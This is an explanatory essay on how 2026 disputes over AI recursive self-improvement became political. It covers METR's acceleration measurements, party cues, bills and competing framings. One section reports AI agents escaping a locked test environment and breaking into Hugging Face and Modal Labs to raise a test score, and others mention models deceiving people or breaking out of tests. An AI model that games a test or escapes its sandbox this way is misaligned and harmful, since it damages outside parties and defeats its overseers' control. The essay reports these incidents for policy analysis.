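# How disputed AI risk claims become political, and whether early evidence can prevent polarisation

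## What a disputed technical risk claim is, and what it means for one to become political

A disputed technical risk claim is a warning about technology that depends on technical facts specialists have not settled, and that would matter a great deal to everyone else if it proved right. The leading example in artificial intelligence is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. RSI was a specialist subject for decades, but in 2026 companies, legislators and campaigners argued over it in public. Some people who work on AI safety hope that testing the claim openly, before political parties take sides, will keep the parties' supporters from dividing over it later. Whether this would work depends partly on what RSI's proponents are claiming, because they make several claims at once.

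### Good's argument and the four claims inside it

Good (1962), a British statistician, described an intelligence explosion before he gave it that name. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater expense, one with that of a baby, and finally a "baby Newton". People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good (1965) made the idea into a short argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. If a machine far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, it could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In the passage as Gizmodo quotes it, Good goes on to call this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided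 it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it, a condition that later retellings often leave out.

Writers now use the term RSI for quite different things. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where humans still do almost all the work and the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay from the company that makes the Claude models, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". RSI has therefore begun in Ord's sense but not in Anthropic's, though the two could agree on every fact about what current AI systems do.

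The term is easier to discuss as four separate claims. The acceleration claim is that AI speeds up AI research. The feedback claim is that this speed-up leads to further speed-ups. The control claim is that the resulting systems escape human control. The policy claim is that governments should therefore act.

Researchers can now measure the acceleration of AI R&D. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credits AI assistance with some 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to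 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. That range is wide, but better data could narrow it.

The feedback claim needs more than a measured speed-up. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a growing AI share of research work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process in which each round of improvement makes the next one easier. Ord gives the simplest model of such a process:

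dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI, k is a constant and r measures how strongly current capability drives further improvement. Growth is slower than exponential if r is below 1 and exponential if r equals 1. If r is above 1, the curve reaches infinity in finite time, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real growth to follow it that far. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same test to the efficiency of AI algorithms. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, often by using up the easy ideas, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI that does more of the searching. The acceleration sustains itself only if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the output of new improvements by more than 1%, with human labour and computing power held fixed. In older industries, from farming to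 semiconductors, the increase is well below 1%.

Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how strong the feedback loop is, and a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts its present strength below the threshold, though rising. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) records the position of critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet, who expect diminishing returns or more basic limits to prevent AI from rapidly escaping human understanding. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is more alarmed by the METR figures. Her subtitle says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", and that condition is the crux of the dispute.

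Evidence on control is even harder to get, because the claim concerns systems that nobody has built. Ord worries that RSI might speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and society's ability to respond, that a single AI with bad aims could corrupt all its successors, and that larger jumps between models would leave less chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful ones. Anthropic thinks models might instead become capable and well-intentioned enough to solve the problem themselves or to stop, but counts this among the things it is least certain about. Experiments on today's models can make either outcome more or less plausible, but they cannot directly test how future systems will behave.

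No measurement will settle the policy claim, because it depends on values as well as facts. Two people who assign the same probability to losing control may still disagree about how long a delay in medical research they would accept, or whether they fear a foreign rival more than a powerful regulator. People can also draw very different policies from the same technical argument. In 1965 Good argued that an intelligence explosion was possible and called for haste, writing that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Anthropic now says that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who leads. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that governments first gain visibility into what companies are automating, then develop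 ways to steer the process and prepare for it. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes speed limits and bans on certain approaches.

In public, the four claims usually appear together. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) puts a measurement and a policy demand in one headline. A reader who dislikes the demand has a reason to distrust the measurement before learning how METR made it.

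### What politicisation means

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, borrow a definition that the political scientist Pieter de Wilde and two co-authors developed for disputes over the European Union. An issue becomes politicised when it grows more prominent, more actors join the argument, and opinion polarises, either because people take more extreme positions or because the undecided middle shrinks. All three conditions are required, so the definition excludes a flood that dominates the news without dividing opinion, as well as a bitter quarrel among a few dozen specialists that no one else notices.

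Garibay-Petersen and colleagues judge that, by this standard, AI has been thoroughly politicised since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their evidence of polarisation, however, is a quarrel among "enthusiasts", "catastrophists" and critics of both, most of them technologists and commentators. None of these groups is a political party, so an issue can meet the definition even when Democratic and Republican voters hold much the same views on it.

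For this reason, it matters which group is divided. Surveys measure public polarisation as a partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between two parties' supporters on the same question. Even when the gap is wide, supporters of the same party can differ. *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman, 2025) sets out to explain why some Republicans and Democrats have polarised and others have not. Politicians show their divisions in votes, bills and speeches, and may divide years before voters' views shift. Experts can divide along lines unrelated to party, as economists and computer scientists do over diminishing returns.

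Politicians were slow to divide over AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 American states in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support across parties, even for regulation that might have been expected to split them. One reason was that there were no party cues, which are signals from a party or its leaders that show supporters which position to hold. Few people have time to study machine learning, and a cue lets them take a position without doing so. When neither party has given a cue, legislators can compromise without seeming disloyal, and voters have to judge by something else.

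Framing is the presentation of an issue so that one consideration stands out. The same AI system can be presented as a matter of economic growth, rivalry with China or civil rights, and each frame attracts different allies and opponents. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) counted news articles on each kind of AI risk and tested whether the counts varied with an outlet's political leaning. It reports that right-leaning outlets in the United States covered the danger that government would misuse AI to promote left-wing views and restrict free speech. A reader who knows AI risk mainly as a threat of censorship will interpret a call for government oversight differently from one who knows it as a threat of losing control of AI.

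Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by whether it suits one's existing beliefs or one's group. People often judge a problem by whether they like the proposed remedy. Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About* describes research by Kafka and Campbell on "solution spillover". When people repeatedly see a problem paired with one side's solution, opponents of the solution come to doubt that the problem matters. By this account, if RSI is frequently paired with bans or new agencies, opponents of regulation would come to doubt the acceleration claim, whatever the measurements show.

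### The early-evidence claim as a chain

The early-evidence claim is that testing a disputed risk publicly, before parties take sides, reduces later polarisation. On this account, public tests bring experts to agreement, and party leaders would then look foolish or reckless if they denied what the experts agree on. The leaders therefore send no opposing cues, so the public does not split.

Tests may not produce agreement, because their results can be interpreted in several ways. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of this evidence had multiple plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Experts may also agree on the claim being tested but still dispute the one that matters. For example, they could agree that AI has doubled the pace of research and still disagree about the feedback claim. The science-policy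 scholar Daniel Sarewitz has argued that more research can even make a political dispute worse.

Even where experts agree, politicians may not follow them. Jacobson and colleagues found that sponsors of early AI bills kept support from both parties partly by bringing in credible academics. But the researchers studied only laws that passed, so their cases cannot show how often the same tactic failed. They also found that cooperation weakened once AI became attached to issues already identified with one party, lobbyists organised, and mild measures gave way to stronger ones, all of which can happen while experts still agree.

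Research on climate policy suggests two reasons why leaders might ignore a consensus. American University's *Dana Fisher, Up and Down With… Polarisation?* (2025) distinguishes an "intrinsic" account, in which climate beliefs are a core part of political identity, from an "instrumental" one, in which politicians sharpen the conflict when events draw attention to it. If the first is right for AI, evidence helps only before the identity forms. If the second is right, politicians may use a dramatic test result to sharpen the conflict. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19* (2026), expects AI to "activate existing cleavages" and become a partisan issue, as trade and immigration did. On that view, polarisation depends mainly on the parties, and an early test of the technology changes little.

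The public may divide even if its leaders do not, because of partisan media or dislike of a proposed remedy. It may also divide later. The newsletter The Garden of Forking Paths describes several questions about new technology as near "blank slates" with no obvious party line, and predicts that they will eventually polarise. Early evidence might then delay polarisation by a few years, which could be useful if governments legislated in that time.

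It is also hard to show that early evidence prevents polarisation. If experts test a risk early and the parties never divide over it, the test may have prevented the division, or neither party may ever have had anything to gain from one. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment or a comparison with similar risks that went untested.

### Whether politicisation is something to prevent

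Those who fear politicisation argue that if opposition to AI safeguards became part of one party's identity, that party could block new laws whenever it held enough seats and repeal old ones whenever it won office. Safeguards that lapse every few years may be little better than none against a danger that persists. If the feedback claim is true, there may also be no time to wait for a friendlier majority. President Trump has already rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which shows how easily a change of government can undo a measure.

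Party conflict does not always end in paralysis, though. A Leiden Security and Global Affairs analysis of the EU's responses to crises found that prominence, polarisation and the number of actors affected policy less than scholars of politicisation suggest, and that integration could still go ahead. The comparison has limits, since the worry in the American case is about two parties taking turns in power, which does not happen in the EU.

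Others think political conflict over AI is legitimate and even overdue. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues hold that politicisation can be good if it opens a powerful technology to democratic choice. They examined 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, most from the year after ChatGPT's release, and criticise ways of talking about AI that they think prevent such choice. Talk of what AI will do to "humanity", they argue, conceals that some groups stand to lose far more than others, and makes it harder for those groups to organise. Talk of AI as a force with its own momentum leaves citizens able only to react, when in fact companies are making decisions. Confident timelines and demands for urgent action then make ordinary democratic procedure look too slow, and hand authority to whoever seems best placed to respond, often the same companies.

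Part of their case is dated, because they supported it with the weaknesses of models such as GPT-4, and METR can now measure the pace they thought commentators were overstating. Their political point does not depend on those details. Even if every warning about RSI were correct, it would not follow that the people who issued the warnings should decide how to respond. Conflict can also be informative. In the University of Oslo's *Assessing Actually-Existing Trajectories of EU Politicisation*, Christopher Lord and de Wilde argue that domestic conflict, carried by media debate, may be the most promising route to a democratic politics of the EU.

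This objection also applies to early testing. If outsiders cannot inspect a test, the public has to take experts on trust. The redactions in METR's assessment, which Anthropic justified as protecting information that could help other developers, require this trust from readers. Sponsors can also claim too much for a test by presenting a measured speed-up as if it settled the case for a ban or for doing nothing. The early-evidence claim is easiest to defend when limited to the prediction that voters of different parties will accept roughly the same figure for how fast AI research is accelerating, while continuing to argue about what to give up to slow it.

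## How recursive self-improvement was argued over in public in 2026

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) came to wide public attention in June 2026 through figures that one company released about its own work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already written in December 2025 that RSI could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By December 2026, the US president had called fears of AI catastrophe a hoax, a congressman wanted to ban RSI, and the British prime minister planned to raise it at the G20.

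### The June essay and the share sale

Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June under the name of the Anthropic Institute, the part of Anthropic that studies AI's effects on society. They reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase by May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They warned that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. They also found that Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue.

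The essay describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, AI might do most of the research while people set its direction, or AI systems might build their own successors. Anthropic considers the first unlikely and thinks the evidence points to the second. Anthropic's main forecast therefore stops short of full RSI, although the essay's title is about full RSI.

The company's support for a pause was also narrower than it sounded. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, and listed what was still needed to make that possible. Laboratories in several countries would have to take part, and someone would have to decide what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. They noted that verification would also be hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and arms-control inspections took decades to build. Later accounts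 left out much of this. Fortune (2026) wrote the next day that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause".

Fortune also pointed out that the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, which supported a second reading of the essay, as marketing. The personal blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) notes that some of the same people had worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now looks quaint. It calls a pause "pretty convenient" for a company that would keep earning revenue while its competitors stopped advancing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, was more generous, seeing some marketing in the essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

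Anthropic soon asked for more than a pause option. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had so far supported laws requiring transparency, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, but that binding rules were now necessary. He proposed technical testing for frontier AI models, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's approach to aircraft.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The department cited undefined national security concerns, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the national security law publication Lawfare, describes the measure as an export control that forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July. The order shows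 that Anthropic and the administration were in open conflict three months before the president attacked the company's warnings, and that an administration opposed to AI regulation was willing to block particular models. The order is weak evidence of what officials thought of RSI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it made the company pause its model training. Anthropic announced that its models had also got out of test environments and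 into real computer systems. The two companies' announcements came about a week apart.

By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The signatories stated that competition prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Some signatories went further than the petition. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and feared that governments would tolerate catastrophic risks to avoid falling behind.

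The attack was evidence about control, but not direct evidence about acceleration or feedback, because the agents were cheating on a test rather than designing successors. Campaigners connected the subjects by arguing that if agents that behaved this badly became much more capable within months, people would have less time to find the fault. That argument holds only if the acceleration claim is true and the bad behaviour persists as models improve.

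In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, an August article for Time magazine, Booth (2026) reported that the people building AI feared a violent acceleration. The magazine asked "Should we believe them?" in its summary of the article.

### Eight days in September

Early in September, the industry's leaders seemed to be moving toward agreement. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

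On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press account in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

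The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, concluded from this exchange that the disagreement "was never about the facts". That seems right for the people inside Anthropic. Coxon and Amodei both thought RSI had begun and was dangerous, but they differed over whether a careful company should take part. In a later question-and-answer session, reported by the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 in *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), Coxon said Anthropic had largely started the latest race for RSI because its leaders believed the race was inevitable, which he thought was no reason to join. He also thought they distrusted the American and Chinese governments too much to believe that negotiation could work. Amodei argued in a CNN interview that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, which would also make disaster more likely.

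In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He concedes that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but argues that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet.

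Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of ongoing access an employee has, so they could check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pacing would not stop model training. He also says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

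Altman supported him that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Others thought the proposal was too mild. Olson (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei himself admits researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

President Trump answered in a series of posts on Monday 14 September. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax as well. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*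 (2026) also reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and has described the risks of AI as overblown, took a call from Trump during a podcast interview that day, and that the two agreed there was too much alarm.

Reese (2026), in *Donald Trump's High IQ Hoax*, a newsletter hostile to the president, quotes a post that placed AI warnings beside the "Global Warming Scam" and the investigation of the Trump campaign's links with Russia. The comparison was an unusually explicit party cue, which let supporters judge the warnings without looking at any figures about AI. Someone who already believed that scientists and Democrats had exaggerated climate change could treat RSI as another exaggeration.

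Two days later David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The suspicion predated Trump's posts. On 10 September, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall that the story "Just Got a Lot More Complicated" (*The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*).

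Over those eight days, the dispute shifted from facts to motives. Amodei had made two testable claims, one about the cause of the recent acceleration and one about what a swarm of agents could do within a year. In his posts, as the Associated Press reported them, Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would want regulation and who benefits from the warnings, but he gave no rival estimate for either claim. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observed that the president had recast the debate "in starkly personal terms". Amodei's supporters could hardly have used more data from Anthropic to persuade people who thought the company was running a campaign.

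METR published its independent assessment of acceleration at Anthropic in October, after Trump had signalled his position, so this episode cannot show what effect the assessment would have had if it had come first. On the question of control, outside evidence did come first. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, and Amodei relied on that work in his essay, but Trump still dismissed the danger. One president's reaction to one investigation is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that leaders stay quiet once independent experts have reported.

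### A divided White House

Trump gave a clearer cue than his administration, which was divided over AI policy. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) had described the divisions on 2 September, before Coxon resigned. *Existential threat divides White House* (Raw Story, 2026), relaying The Atlantic, reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, seemed open to regulation, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted the government to stay out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut ties with Anthropic in a separate dispute, after the company refused to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that senior officials had been meeting almost daily to plan possible guardrails.

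The president did not speak for everyone on the right. He was rejecting calls for more oversight from technology leaders including Elon Musk, and Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, expected a conflict between Trump and Congress, which his own party then controlled. By early October Trump had created a "super intelligence" task force. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, wrote that it would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Wiles, who had coordinated AI policy for eight months, later left her post, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes an effort to find a new coordinator. A Republican voter would have had to follow the news closely, not just the president's posts, to see these disagreements.

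### Bills, elections and proposals for limits

The claim entered Congress from the left in September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects, as the headline indicates, that the list of traits would cover systems people already use.

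In November Casar called for a narrower ban, on RSI alone, and named it a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would still need a definition of RSI. Under Ord's broad definition, every leading laboratory would already be breaking the law. Under Anthropic's narrow one, the ban would forbid something no company has yet done, and a company might avoid it by keeping one person to approve each step. A workable law would probably have to set a threshold between the two, based on a measured share of research work done by AI or a measured rate of progress. Legislators would then depend on the kind of measurement METR is trying to make.

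Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These issues are separate from recursive self-improvement. The publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation had become much more likely. From January, a Democratic Congress may be sending AI bills to Trump, a Republican president who would have to sign them and who has called the danger a hoax. That would encourage voters to see the question as one between parties, even if many Republicans in Congress voted for the bills.

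The claim met less resistance from leaders abroad. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would set out principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before any British AI bill.

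On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Following a suggestion from Pachocki, they proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower number means better prediction.

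Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text, so the limit would barely restrict it. Kaplan and the two OpenAI leaders were again arguing about measurement, a subject that had hardly come up in the September quarrel. They could do so because all three already accepted that some limit might be necessary.

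### Five ways of framing the claim

**Loss of control** is the frame used by Coxon, Amodei, Altman, Burnham and the petitioners. The strongest version of the argument starts with today's models, which occasionally deceive people or break out of tests. If such models design their successors, these faults may be passed on and grow while people understand each generation less. This argument does not depend on predicting an intelligence explosion. The usual reply is that the incidents so far did little damage and happened in tests that engineers can secure better. Both sides could be right about the incidents, but they disagree about the claim about loss of control, and even Anthropic is unsure about it.

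Trump most often framed the issue as rivalry with China, and many people who fear losing control of AI share the worry. If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese ones could take the lead. Models that anyone can download are also already spreading advanced abilities beyond any government's control. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone slow down. This argument disputes only the policy claim, and it is stronger if the acceleration and feedback claims are true, because a small lead would then become a large one.

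Altman and Amodei answer the argument from rivalry by calling for international coordination with verification. Coxon disputes the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma itself. Racing is the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma only if the winner gains something by winning. If the first country to reach self-improving AI also loses control of it, that country gains nothing, so it would have reason to hold back even while its rival went ahead. The argument from rivalry therefore assumes that this loss of control won't happen or is at least unlikely, though the people who make the argument seldom say so.

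Those who treat the warnings as **science fiction** dispute the feedback claim. They include Huang, who considers the risks overblown, and to some extent Trump, though his word "hoax" also accused people of bad faith. The best case for this view appears in Anthropic's own essay. Growth that looks exponential may be the steep part of an S-shaped curve, and chips, electricity or research judgement may run short. Speeding up one part of a process also moves the delay to another part, and Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Favaro and Clark reply that none of the abilities they can measure has levelled off so far. Past growth cannot prove that growth will continue, but the sceptics' case also rests on a forecast, which the word "fiction" obscures. Amodei's warning about a botnet depends only on another year of fast progress, not on an intelligence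 explosion.

**Distraction from present harms** is an older complaint. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked laboratories to pause the training of their largest models for six months. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other researchers in AI ethics replied that talk of imagined future minds was distracting people from the exploitation of workers, the copying of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Many safety researchers thought the ethicists were ignoring the larger danger. Because the complaint is about priorities, it can hold even if all three factual claims about RSI are true.

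By 2026 the quarrel mattered less politically. According to Axios, sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres had led the campaign for a slowdown before the companies' own scientists took it up. People who want fewer data centres because of electricity prices can support the same restriction as people who fear RSI. Amodei argues that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation, which addresses part of the ethicists' case. It does not address their concern about power, since under his plan a handful of companies would still build the technology and negotiate its limits.

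In the frame of **self-interested alarm**, critics say that companies exaggerate the danger because they profit from it. The most serious charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A large laboratory can pay for testing and lawyers that a new competitor cannot afford, and a pause would keep the current leaders ahead. Frightening claims about a product may also attract investors before a share sale. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. He points to the company's unilateral promise to admit outside evaluators, which burdens Anthropic and binds no competitor. Another partial answer is that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

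Trump's version does not fit well with the charge of regulatory capture. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, greed cannot explain why they want them. Stocks also slipped that Monday morning at the prospect of slower construction, which would be surprising if investors took the warnings as advertising. Yet a company could profit from mild rules and be ruined by strict ones, so each proposal has to be judged separately.

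Critics who believe the warnings also question Anthropic's conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 18 November, accepts the danger and blames the company for hurrying towards it instead of acting on its own warnings. Sacks, by contrast, distrusts Anthropic for raising the alarm.

A motive does not by itself make any of the four claims false, but it is a reason to give less weight to a person's word, especially when there is little other evidence. In June, the public had to take Anthropic's word for the 80% figure because only Anthropic could count the code. Suspicion of the company was therefore reasonable, and it will remain so until outsiders can repeat the count.

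## What has been measured about AI speeding up AI research

Evidence for recursive self-improvement (RSI) could come from any of four steps: AI agents complete research tasks, researchers get more done, the company's models improve faster, and the better models speed up the next round by more than the last. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones happen. For example, an agent that writes an experiment in ten minutes changes little if the experiment then waits a week for chips. A company can also improve its models faster by hiring more people, so faster improvement alone doesn't show that AI caused it. The feedback claim is about the fourth step, but nearly all the measurements published in 2026 are about the first three.

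### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, measured how fast Anthropic as a whole improves its models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's evaluators were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and that their combined time equalled about two and a half full-time posts. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

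The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. An index of this kind has no natural unit, so analysts must assume how task difficulty is distributed before they can say that one gain is twice as large as another. Other assumptions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks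 than its competitors' models.

The choice of Anthropic models also affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and no other change of pace. Adding newer, unreleased models makes a lasting change more plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

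The cause was harder to establish. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of the Mythos jump, had suggested that the model might just be unusually large, in which case progress would slow again once computing power returned to its trend. METR could see the training figures and confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR estimates that other causes played a large part in late 2025 but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. That share implies that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate if the overall pace doubled, or to 1.24 times if the overall pace rose only to 1.3 times.

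### What the redactions cost

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose where a redaction affected a finding. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions were most damaging in the part of the assessment closest to the feedback claim. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis behind this finding. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, which describes the past, but must rely on METR's judgment about what might interrupt it.

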